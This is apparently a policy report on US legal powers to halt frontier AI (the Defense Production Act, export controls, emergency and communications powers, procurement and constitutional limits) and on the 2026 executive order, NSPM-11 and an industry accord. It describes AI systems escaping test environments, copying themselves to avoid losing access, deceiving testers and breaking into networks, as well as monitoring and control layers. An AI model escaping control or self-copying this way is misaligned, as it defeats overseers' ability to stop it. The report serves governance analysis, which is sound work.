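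Congress has to renew most of the DPA periodically. The Act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, but a stopgap funding law extended it to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The President signed the law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In October the administration announced up to $150 million in DPA funding for oil refineries (Department of Energy, *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026).

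The Defense Production Act could lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new rated contracts, but orders under existing rated contracts can arguably continue, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, a guide by the law firm Haynes Boone. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Palmer, 2026) proposed extending the Act to September 2031, while the stopgap law extended it by ten weeks.

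The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions of the Act that never expire, including section 708. Section 708 gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the President has approved for national defense. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI companies could use it to agree on a pause, or on how quickly training runs may grow. Such an agreement could halt training at several companies at once without any of the legal doubts about Title I, but each company would have to join voluntarily.

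### Export controls

BIS, the export control office, gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers software and technology as well as goods. BIS normally publishes rules, but it can also send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which immediately requires that company to have a license for a specified export. Nvidia received one on August 26, 2022, about sales of certain AI chips to China and Russia.

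The regulations define "export" so broadly that it can include showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States or posting non-public data on the internet. BIS could therefore restrict the transfer of model weights to a foreign server, or a foreign engineer's access to them in California. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers weights the clearest fit for these rules. It is far less clear whether a foreign customer who uses a model over the internet receives an export. That question became urgent in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models.

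The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has the most power over foreign projects. It can restrict the chips they buy, list companies that cannot receive any controlled item without a license, and bar Americans from helping with certain work abroad, including the production of some advanced chips in China. BIS would have to act before a model's weights are published. It has almost no power over them afterward, because the regulations generally exempt information that anyone can obtain without restriction.

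Export controls mostly cannot stop a domestic training run. If the Bureau of Industry and Security controlled a model's weights, the developer would have to keep them from its foreign researchers, who are an important part of the workforce at American AI companies. That would slow the work, but American citizens and permanent residents could continue it. Rozenshtein points out that the foreign researchers might also be the people best able to fix the model.

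A company would find it hard to challenge a letter in court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from most of the ordinary rules on public comment and judicial review, so the company would have to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### Emergency powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) allows the President to regulate or prohibit transactions that involve a foreign country or foreign national. The President must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or in substantial part from abroad. The President can declare the emergency and issue an order on the same day, and the Treasury or Commerce Department usually carries out the order. IEEPA was the sole or main basis for 65 of 71 emergencies in a count that Bullock and colleagues cite.

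The President could use IEEPA to freeze a foreign AI company's American assets or keep its models off the American market. Bullock and colleagues suggest that the government could also require American developers to pass a safety evaluation before they sell subscriptions abroad. The President could not use IEEPA to stop a training run that involves no foreign person.

Congress exempted personal communications and "informational materials" from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), mainly to protect the exchange of things like books, films and news. No court has settled whether the exemption covers model weights. A developer would argue that a file of weights is information and that a chatbot's answers are text. The government would reply that weights work more like a machine. In 2020 two federal judges relied on the exemption to block President Trump's attempt to ban the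 video app TikTok under IEEPA. Congress later passed a law specifically about TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. The Court has become warier of emergency orders, and early in 2026 it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which rested on IEEPA.

Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934 is more drastic and much less certain. After proclaiming a war or national emergency, the President can close or take over devices that emit radio waves within a wide range of frequencies and are "suitable for use as a navigational aid beyond five miles". Many modern computers technically fit this description, though servers that communicate only through optical fiber may not. In theory, the President could use section 606(c) within hours against a training run, a deployed model or an escaped copy on rented machines. No President has ever used it, and a judge would have to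 accept that a provision about radio and navigation extends to data centers. Bullock and colleagues think the government is unlikely to try to use it this way.

### Federal purchasing

The government has more freedom as a customer. Federal law allows the Secretary of War to exclude a supplier from contracts for sensitive military systems because of a "supply chain risk". A 2018 statute allows the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the DNI to order the agencies in their areas to stop buying a product or remove it. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, which takes weeks, but there is a faster procedure for urgent cases.

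Such an order ends only federal use of a model. These laws are mainly about sabotage, spying and hidden functions, so the order best suits a foreign product with a suspected backdoor. It is a poor fit for an American developer's model that is dangerous by accident. Rozenshtein calls the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk "legally dubious".

Agencies can also write safety conditions into contracts. Bullock and colleagues imagine a standard clause that forbids contractors to publish a sufficiently advanced model until reviewers have judged it safe. Courts have generally required only a reasonably close connection between such conditions and the aim of economical and efficient purchasing, so the clause would probably survive a legal challenge. However, changing the government-wide purchasing rules takes months, and a developer can escape the condition by giving up federal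 money. The clause could close that gap by forbidding contractors to do business with companies that ignore it. A developer that rents chips from a large federal contractor would then have to comply or build its own data center. Bullock and colleagues call this approach novel and aggressive but think it would probably hold up in court.

### Computer crime law

Criminal law is most useful once an AI system has entered somebody else's machines. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits breaking into computers and deliberately damaging them. With a judge's warrant, the FBI can sometimes act on the affected machines directly. In 2021 it used warrants to delete malicious programs from hundreds of American email servers without first asking the owners. An escaped AI system would be harder to remove than those programs, which stayed in place and whose files the FBI had already identified.

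Criminal law is also written for human offenders. Prosecutors have to show that a person acted with intent or knowledge, and a warrant depends on evidence of a crime. If a model broke into a hospital's network without anyone telling it to, it might be unclear whether anyone had committed a crime. The FBI could still act with the hospital's consent, but getting consent would take time if the affected systems had thousands of owners. Prosecutors can charge people who steal model weights, though a conviction does not recover the copies.

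### Powers and targets

The table compares these powers for each of the five targets. "Untested" means the wording might allow an order but no court has considered such a use. Sabotage of a foreign project would rest on military or intelligence law, which the table leaves out.

| Power | Domestic training run | Deployment | Stolen or published weights | Escaped system | Foreign project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
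| DPA priority and allocation orders | Untested | Untested | No | Priority access to chips and services for the response | No |
| DPA information demands | Reports only | Reports only | No | Reports only | No |
| Export controls | Foreign staff's access only | Foreign users, if access is an export | Only before publication | Little | Strong on chips |
| IEEPA | Only with a foreign link | Sales abroad; foreign models sold here | Depends on the exemption | Foreign-owned accounts | Sanctions |
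| Section 606(c) | Untested | Untested | Copies on American machines, untested | American machines, untested | No |
| Purchasing and exclusion | Contractors only | Federal use; contractors | Federal use | No | Federal use of its products |
| Computer crime law | No | No | Prosecution of thieves | American machines, with a warrant or consent | Charges against hackers |

The firmest legal powers apply to foreign projects, foreign users and federal customers. Every power that applies to a domestic training run is untested, indirect or limited to gathering information.

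### Constitutional limits

A President who found no suitable statute might claim the power to act anyway. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so. More recently the Court has developed the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find sweeping powers in vague or old statutes. The doctrine could well apply to a halt to frontier training, because the companies involved are among the largest in the economy. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) concludes that the administration cannot even require companies to submit models for testing before release.

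Mark and Scher (2025) agree in *Governing AI R&D* that a licensing system would need new legislation. Their view carries some weight because they favor such restrictions, and Scher is one of the two researchers who proposed the off switch.

The President has more legal latitude to act against foreign threats. Mehra notes that in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018) the Supreme Court deferred to an order restricting entry from certain countries, partly because Congress had given the President broad powers over immigration and partly because the President has independent powers in foreign affairs. Courts would therefore be more likely to uphold an order that presented a model as a target for Chinese spies than one about an accident in Texas. The foreign connection would have to be real, and the tariff decision indicates that even a foreign emergency does not justify every measure.

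The First Amendment is the main obstacle to stopping publication. In the 1990s, export rules required the computer scientist Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing an encryption program. Federal courts ruled for Bernstein, but the case ended before reaching the Supreme Court, so the constitutional status of software remains unsettled. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model, which researchers write for one another, but not the weights, which only a computer can use. The amendment probably also protects text that people produce with a model's help.

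Much then depends on the kind of restriction. Courts tolerate some licensing systems for expression if the criteria are clear and a judge can quickly review a refusal. Mark and Scher expect a license for releasing models to qualify. A ban on publishing research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 the government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after others published similar information.

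An order to switch off chips raises fewer speech problems, because the First Amendment does not protect hardware. A company could still argue that its choices in training a model express its values. Rozenshtein considers this unsettled, at least where the government wants to force a company to retrain a model.

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. Seizing a data center would clearly require compensation, but temporarily shutting one down probably would not. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. In 1958, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* that the government owed the mine owners nothing, noting that it had neither occupied nor used the mines. A peacetime halt that lasted for years would be harder to defend against a compensation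 claim, since the chips would lose most of their value. Owners usually have to sue for money afterwards and cannot use the claim to block the order, so the compensation requirement mainly affects how much a halt would cost the government.

The government also owes a company a fair procedure, but in an emergency the hearing can come after the shutdown. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld a federal surface mining law that let inspectors close a mine immediately if it endangered the public. The owner could then seek temporary relief within days. No comparable law covers AI, although this one would be an obvious model for a power to isolate an escaped system.

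### Is a domestic training run really out of reach?

Suppose a company trains a model in its own data center, with an all-American staff, no foreign investors or customers, and no federal contracts. BIS has no export to control, and the government cannot invoke IEEPA without a foreign party. Computer-intrusion laws do not apply because nobody has broken into a computer, and there is no federal contract to cancel. Only the DPA and section 606(c) remain, and using either would require a court to accept an application with no close precedent.

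Real AI companies have many more connections to foreign countries and to the government. They employ foreign researchers, sell subscriptions abroad, raise money from foreign investors and often want federal contracts. A determined government could use all of these to pressure a company until it gave in, but a company that believed it was weeks from a breakthrough might hold out. It could move its foreign staff to other work, suspend foreign sales and keep training.

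Some people read the powers more broadly because the Defense Production Act's definition of national defense includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. They also note that official guidance allows priority and allocation orders in response to terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters, and many researchers think frontier models could contribute to all four. On this reading, an order to stop a model that was about to attack the power grid would be an ordinary use of the Act.

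The government might also stop a training run by taking over the chips it runs on. Bullock and colleagues mention a proposal to use priority orders to obtain cloud computing in a crisis. A large enough order would displace other customers, and it would rest on the best-established part of the DPA, since the cloud company would be selling its normal product. At an assumed $2 an hour each, 100,000 chips would cost $4.8 million a day, which the federal government could afford in an emergency. But the order would need a genuine defense purpose, and a judge might find that an order meant only to displace the training run lacked one. A developer with its own data center could also refuse, because companies may normally reject orders for a service they do not sell, although the Commerce Department can override that exception.

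The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and is not a security agency, offers another possible route. Federal agencies have rarely made American companies destroy models, but the FTC has required it in several settlements with companies that built models with illegally collected data. Bullock and colleagues think the FTC could seek similar settlements with developers whose careless practices endanger consumers. But such cases usually take months or years, and consumer protection is an awkward basis for dealing with weapons or escaped systems.

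Finally, the government may not need to win in court. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who wrote that in some cases "the availability of potential authority is sufficient leverage." The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework for testing frontier models is "voluntary" in name only, even though it formally disclaims any licensing. Threats work best on a company that depends on the government's goodwill. They also bypass the evidence, deadlines and appeals that a statute would require, which makes political abuse easier.

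Whether an order would hold depends heavily on the length of the halt. A company that received a DPA order would probably comply under protest, because refusal can be a crime, and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take several days. A legally doubtful order might hold for a weekend, long enough to isolate one system, but it would be unlikely to support a six-month pause. The gap between foreign and domestic powers is therefore widest for long halts. Even for a short halt, the government would need to choose the statute and draft the order in advance, because an emergency would leave little time for legal research.

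### Bills in Congress

The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The House passed it in January 2026, but it was not yet law in June, when Rozenshtein discussed it. The bill would settle much of the argument about foreign access and let BIS apply export controls to foreign developers who rent American chips through the cloud, but it would add no power to stop a domestic training run.

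Three other proposals would regulate frontier AI directly. None had become law by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Such a law would provide the clear authority from Congress that the major questions doctrine requires.

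Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. This would give companies more freedom, but it could also make an order to block a model harder to defend in court. A judge would have less to measure the order against, and the company could more easily claim that officials had singled it out.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, so officials would no longer have to find a legal reason to intervene. Mark and Scher's analysis of licensing suggests that such a rule could survive a First Amendment challenge if it included clear procedures. They are more concerned that agencies work slowly compared with AI companies. Approval at release would also come too late to prevent harm a model causes during training or internal use.

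The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so officials could learn of an accident without waiting for a telephone call. Developers would be liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would fill part of the gap that criminal law leaves when no human intended the harm. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, a power that applies to development itself. Most of the measures would start 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028.

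None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. LawAI, the institute that published Bullock and colleagues' survey, points out that the President generally cannot override state laws alone either. State laws add few powers to stop AI, however. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of forty legal instruments from several countries, lists no power to halt an AI system in New York's 2025 law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, or in Utah's AI Policy Act. A California law does require AI providers to revoke a customer's license within 96 hours if they learn that the customer has modified the system so that it no longer discloses that its output comes from AI.

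## Official documents on who does what

A legal power is of little use in an emergency unless some office is responsible for using it. Between June and October 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies many new AI tasks through an executive order, a national security memorandum and a task force, and signed an accord with six AI companies. The tasks mostly concern cyber defense, testing and the government's own use of AI. Neither the order nor the published part of the memorandum makes any office responsible for stopping a dangerous AI system.

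### The 2024 arrangements

The division of work began with National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which President Biden signed in October 2024. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a page in an online collection of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. Biden made the AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department office that later became CAISI, the companies' main contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The institute was to seek early tests of at least two frontier models within 180 days. NSA had to develop fast classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and the Energy Department had to do the same for nuclear and radiological dangers. Neither these agencies nor the institute could block a release.

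Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, and replaced them with a new memorandum, NSPM-11, which gives the Commerce Department no tasks. An executive order he signed three days earlier covers the testing of commercial models.

### The executive order of June 2

The order came after Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong cyber capabilities, alarmed the government. According to Horizon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called those capabilities a "step function change" and met the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced the model. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting. Susie Wiles, the White House Chief of Staff, reportedly pushed for a voluntary approach, and the adviser David Sacks is said to have intervened to delay an earlier version. This history helps explain why the order is almost entirely about hacking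 and why Treasury has a leading role.

The title of the order is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave Treasury, NSA and CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark, a set of secret tests that measure a model's advanced cyber capabilities, and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The procedure it describes has four steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model".
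2. The NSA Director decides, using the benchmark and after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

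The 30-day period comes before the first release to outside partners, so officials may see a model well before the public does. But by then the developer may have finished training it, and its own staff may have used it for months. The order sets no time limit on internal use and does not require a developer to start the procedure.

If NSA found that a model could break into the computer systems of most of the country's hospitals, the order would let officials share that assessment with the developer and help choose its partners, but the company would still decide whether to release, delay or delete the model.

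One clause of the order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Agencies therefore cannot use the order itself to make approval compulsory, but another clause preserves the powers they already have by law. The Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models later the same month.

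The threshold for a covered model depends only on cyber capabilities. It would exclude a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking, as well as a model whose main danger was that it deceived its testers. The test is still fairly useful for detecting possible runaway systems, because a model needs hacking skills to escape from a well-secured data center and keep running elsewhere.

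Other parts of the order are aimed at ordinary hackers but could also help after an escape. Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. An escaped agent would probably use the same flaws, and officials could use the clearinghouse to reach the people who can fix them. The Attorney General must also prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI, including AI agents, to break into computers, though this assumes there is a human culprit.

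### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on August 1. The following Tuesday, officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to go over the new voluntary framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the government had not published the framework and that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this.

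Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could otherwise train a model to do badly on known questions, and attackers could learn which weaknesses worry NSA most. The reason for keeping the procedure secret is less clear. A small company cannot easily follow a framework it has not seen, and small companies will be able to train dangerous models as the cost of a given capability falls. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the framework specifies what happens when a test goes badly, which the order does not.

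The large developers seem to take part in government testing. Unnamed sources in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described a voluntary review process that the government had used by early October for the top models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Commerce Department manages the process, which is surprising because the June order gave that department only a small role.

### NSA or CAISI

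The order gives the most important judgment to the NSA Director, while NIST, which contains CAISI, is only one of the offices to consult. Horizon reported that this surprised some people because CAISI already had agreements with the leading developers and a mandate to evaluate cyber and biological risks. OpenAI and other companies publicly argued that a civilian agency should run the evaluations. OpenAI also published a plan for a federal framework in the week of the order. Khan (2026), in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that the plan would turn recent and pending state laws into national rules, so the company was asking for some federal regulation.

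The main argument for NSA is its expertise. The agency has one of the government's largest groups of cyber specialists, and it can compare a model's abilities with what foreign hackers are known to do, much of which is secret. It also has experience with classified networks, which the most serious attacks would target.

CAISI can publish many of its methods and results, so outside researchers can check them for mistakes. It also has no operational use for the capabilities it measures. The NSA Director, by contrast, also commands Cyber Command, which could benefit from a model that easily breaks into networks, even though the NSA role requires treating that model as a danger. Foreign customers might also hesitate to buy a model that an American spy agency has examined for a month.

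The chain of command may matter more for a halt than the quality of the tests. A warning from CAISI goes to the Secretary of Commerce, whose department also runs export controls and holds most of the priority powers under the Defense Production Act. A warning from NSA goes to the Secretary of War, who can cancel contracts and take models off military networks but has little power over a company's other customers. Either Secretary could contact the other, but an emergency procedure would have to specify who does so, and the published order does not.

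Neither office is the obvious judge of every danger, since the Energy Department's laboratories know the most about nuclear weapons and also have experts in biology and chemistry. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also uncertain, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios suggested that the Energy Department, the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies could evaluate AI's ability to help with such weapons.

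In practice, NSA's AI Security Center already helps CAISI with evaluations, and CAISI leads the unclassified ones. Together with the reviews in the Commerce Department, this looks rather like the 2024 arrangement that Trump rescinded. Curi's sources do not say who makes the final decision when the two offices disagree about a model.

### Too few people

The order assigned a great deal of work to offices with small or shrinking staffs. The National Cyber Director's office takes part in nearly every step but has only a few dozen employees, and some of its AI specialists had recently left when Horizon published its guide in June. CISA had also lost staff, was on its third acting director, and had gone without a Senate-confirmed one for some time. The order gave CISA 30 days to issue binding cyber defense directives to civilian agencies, expand its programs for AI-based defense, and help rural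 hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. CISA had another 30 days to finish the benchmark and framework with NSA and Treasury.

Horizon runs a fellowship that places specialists in such offices, so it has an interest in emphasizing the shortage, but anyone in Washington can check the departures and vacancies. Treasury's capacity is less clear. Six months earlier, few people would have expected it to lead on AI, and Horizon found limited public information about which Treasury offices would do the work.

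The order's one direct remedy is to require the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, to expand the cybersecurity branch of Tech Force, which brings technologists into agencies for limited periods. This may help over a year or two, although recruits still need security clearances and time to learn how their agency works.

### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is longer than the order and, unlike the order, is meant to get AI into military and intelligence work faster. An accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), presents it as a way to put the best systems "into the hands of America's warfighters and intelligence professionals". Several of the memorandum's tasks could still be useful in a halt. The table gives their deadlines as dates,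 counted from June 5.

| Task | Who leads | Deadline | Possible use in a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give priority to intelligence on foreign AI | DNI | None | Noticing and judging foreign projects |
| Form partnerships with companies to secure their AI | War, Energy, DNI and NSA | October 3 | Protecting weights; knowing the companies' systems |
| Standardize testing methods for national security AI | War, through NSA, and DNI | October 3 | Judging the danger |
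| Write a joint strategy for AI risks and basic security | DNI, War and NSA | October 3 | Controlling the agencies' own systems |
| Begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts | OPM | October 3 | Extra specialists |
| Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | White House science adviser and budget office | September 3 | A safe place to examine a model |
| Update the rules on autonomous weapons | War | September 3 | Human control of weapons |
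| Issue a classified annex | Not stated | September 3 | Unknown |

The order to collect intelligence on foreign AI covers chips, data centers, models and applications, as well as other governments' AI policies. An analyst following all of these might notice that a Chinese company has bought far more chips than its public products need, or that Beijing has started to treat a laboratory as a state secret. The State Department must also prepare a strategy for sharing findings with allies, whose help the United States would need to stop a foreign project by any means short of sabotage.

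The partnerships run through NSA's AI Security Center and are open only to "willing" companies. Their main purpose is to prevent theft, including malicious distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train a cheaper imitation. The agencies may share intelligence about threats, help vet employees, attack a company's systems in joint exercises, and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. Small Wars Journal (2026), a publication about irregular warfare, compares the partnerships with an existing arrangement between NSA and Anthropic in which AI specialists with security clearances evaluate and harden models.

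These partnerships could be the most useful part of NSPM-11 in an accident, although that isn't their purpose. An NSA engineer who has spent six months on a company's security would know where the weights are, which machines can reach the internet and whom to call outside working hours. That knowledge would shorten several steps of the response. But the engineer would be there at the company's invitation and could not order anyone to shut anything down.

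Under the memorandum, the DNI and the Secretary of War (acting through the NSA Director) must produce methods to test, evaluate, verify and validate AI for national security, including ways to check that highly secure systems still conform to their requirements after they enter service. Common methods would let agencies compare results, which is difficult when each has designed its own test. The methods are meant for systems the government uses, but a good test of whether a system stays under control should also work on models that no agency has bought.

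The reserve would consist of AI experts outside government who would help when an agency needs them. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and points to practical obstacles such as the time needed to get security clearances. OPM had to begin establishing the reserve by October 3, but it did not need to have anyone ready for a crisis by then.

### Who can switch off the military's AI

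One policy in NSPM-11 weighs against relying on developers to shut off AI systems. It requires the national security agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that American personnel depend on, prevent its use, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The military reasons are that a supplier that could turn off a targeting system during a battle would have a power that belongs to commanders, and that an enemy who hacked the supplier would have it too. The memorandum also criticizes earlier administrations for letting agencies become dependent on single vendors.

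But the developer usually knows its model best and may be the first to learn that something is wrong with it. Suppose a company discovers that a model sometimes copies itself when it expects to lose access. The company can cut off its ordinary customers within minutes, but it would have to persuade the Department of War to act on the copy on a military network. The wording is ambiguous, because the words about approval may apply to all three verbs or only to modifications. If they apply to all three, a company could keep a switch that works only with the government's consent.

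The policy therefore makes the government responsible for its own means of stopping these systems. NSPM-11 partly provides for this. It requires the AI that agencies adopt to be controllable, defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed", and makes research on controllability a priority. How well a commander could use that ability in an emergency would depend on technical details that are not in the public text.

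Companies have a financial reason to accept these terms. Agency heads must, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's notice to its clients, treats this as one of the main points for contractors. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year, for example for testing or operational needs, and must report it to the White House. A developer that insisted on a remote shutdown switch for safety reasons could presumably lose its military business.

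The policy would also complicate an international halt. If the United States asked China to stop running its most capable models, China would want to know whether the Pentagon's copies would stop too, and American negotiators could not answer that by saying what the developers would do.

### What the memorandum leaves out

NSPM-11 defines eleven terms, including "AI incident response", which includes preparing for, detecting, analyzing, fixing and recovering from failures of AI systems, whether they come from malfunctions or attacks. The published text does not use the term again, and it does not require any official to prepare such a response, keep a team ready or decide who would be in charge. The memorandum uses the other ten terms, so a task involving incident response may have been cut from an earlier draft or moved to the classified annex.

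Even as a definition, it fits the most worrying cases poorly. It refers to "performance degradation or data loss or spillage", which describes a system that works badly or leaks information, but an agent that escapes from a test environment may be working extremely well. The "control incidents" in the voluntary guide that NIST, NSA and CISA later published fit these cases better, but that guide does not assign the federal response to anyone.

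The intelligence order covers only foreign AI, partly because the law limits spying inside the United States. But the most capable public models come from American companies. The memorandum could have asked agencies to watch for dangerous domestic training through lawful means, such as company reports or chip sales records, but the published text does not. Officials can learn about a domestic accident through a partnership, a voluntary review or a phone call, all of which depend on the company.

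The two documents also leave out offices that would be needed for a halt. As Horizon points out, BIS has no task in either document, although it controls the supply of chips. The National Security Council, the President's usual forum for coordinating the agencies in a crisis, has no role in the executive order, though the National Security Advisor reviews some of the work under NSPM-11.

Some of these omissions may be less serious than they look. The classified annex, due by September 3, was meant to deal with "sensitive national security issues" and could contain an emergency plan, a list of responsible officials or instructions for Cyber Command. A plan for sabotaging foreign AI projects would certainly be secret. But secret instructions would be of limited use in a domestic accident, because the company's engineers, the cloud provider and the local utility would all have to know what to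 do. At a minimum, the name and telephone number of the office in charge would have to be public or known to every developer.

Some members of Congress want to go further on foreign AI. A June amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office set up a permanent group of analysts to follow China's progress toward artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. The amendment also mentions contingency and emergency response plans and strategies to protect the weights of advanced models from hostile states. It would make emergency planning an explicit duty of a named office, though still a military one focused mainly on adversaries.

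### Criticism of NSPM-11 and replies

The privacy group EPIC objected within days that NSPM-11 weakens protections for the public. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy laws while pushing agencies to adopt AI quickly. The guidance accompanying NSM-25 had named specific uses of AI that agencies could not pursue. NSPM-11 instead states general principles, including a ban on unauthorized surveillance and censorship, and leaves the detailed rules for national security systems to a policy due in 90 days.

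*The AI National Security Memorandum Strengthens U.S. Competitive Edge*, published by the security analysis site OODA Loop, defends the memorandum against such criticism. It argues that once AI has become a strategic asset, governments will naturally set up frameworks to speed up innovation and protect their advantage. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that often supports AI regulation, also welcomed the memorandum. In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, he singled out the updated military policies and the expansion of technical talent.

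EPIC's worry and Rocco's approval are compatible, since a government can hire better engineers and still have weaker rules. EPIC has the stronger point about the text, because a general promise to obey the Constitution adds little to a duty that officials already have. How much protection disappeared depends on the detailed policy. The speed of adoption may matter more to the prospects of a halt than either point. The more tasks the armed forces give to frontier models, the more disruptive an order to stop those models would be, and the harder it would be for the Secretary of War to recommend one.

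Two experts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a research organization, saw the memorandum as a useful but incomplete step. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the next step should come from Congress. One reason to involve Congress is durability, since NSM-25 lasted less than two years and a later president could replace NSPM-11 just as easily. A statute could also give agencies legal powers that a memorandum cannot create.

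### The accord with six companies

After the summer's disclosures that AI models had escaped from test environments, Trump asked the companies to police themselves. On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

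1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during both training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts on them.

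The accord is broader than the June order because it covers training as well as release and includes biological and chemical risks. If a company took it seriously, the people in the Friday evening example would have a monitoring system, a second team that had tested it, and directors who expected to hear about failures. These would be most useful in helping them notice a problem and get a decision from the company's own leaders.

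However, none of the four layers reports to the government. The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest suppliers of cloud computing, are not among the six signatories. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also do not commit anyone to pause a training run, so a board committee could decide that closer monitoring was enough.

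Officials think the arrangement has more force than its wording suggests. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, the director of OPM, and others believe outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. Presumably, directors who have read about a dangerous fault cannot safely hide it from investors. The legal risk is greatest for companies listed on a stock exchange, which must make regular disclosures, and OpenAI had just postponed its own listing. Investors also sue after they have lost money, and they may do little about a danger that mostly threatens other people.

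The signatories disagreed among themselves and with Trump's advisers about whether this was enough. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the accord only "a start". Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The text is compatible with both views because it accepts that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

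The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. These meetings could be where developers first warn one another about a training method that caused an accident, which would help prevent a competitor from repeating it. If they used the meetings to agree on a joint pause, they might need the antitrust protection of section 708 of the Defense Production Act.

### The Super Intelligence Force

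Five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other three leaders are Kupor, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, and Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members. According to Fortune, the group reports to Trump and Wiles.

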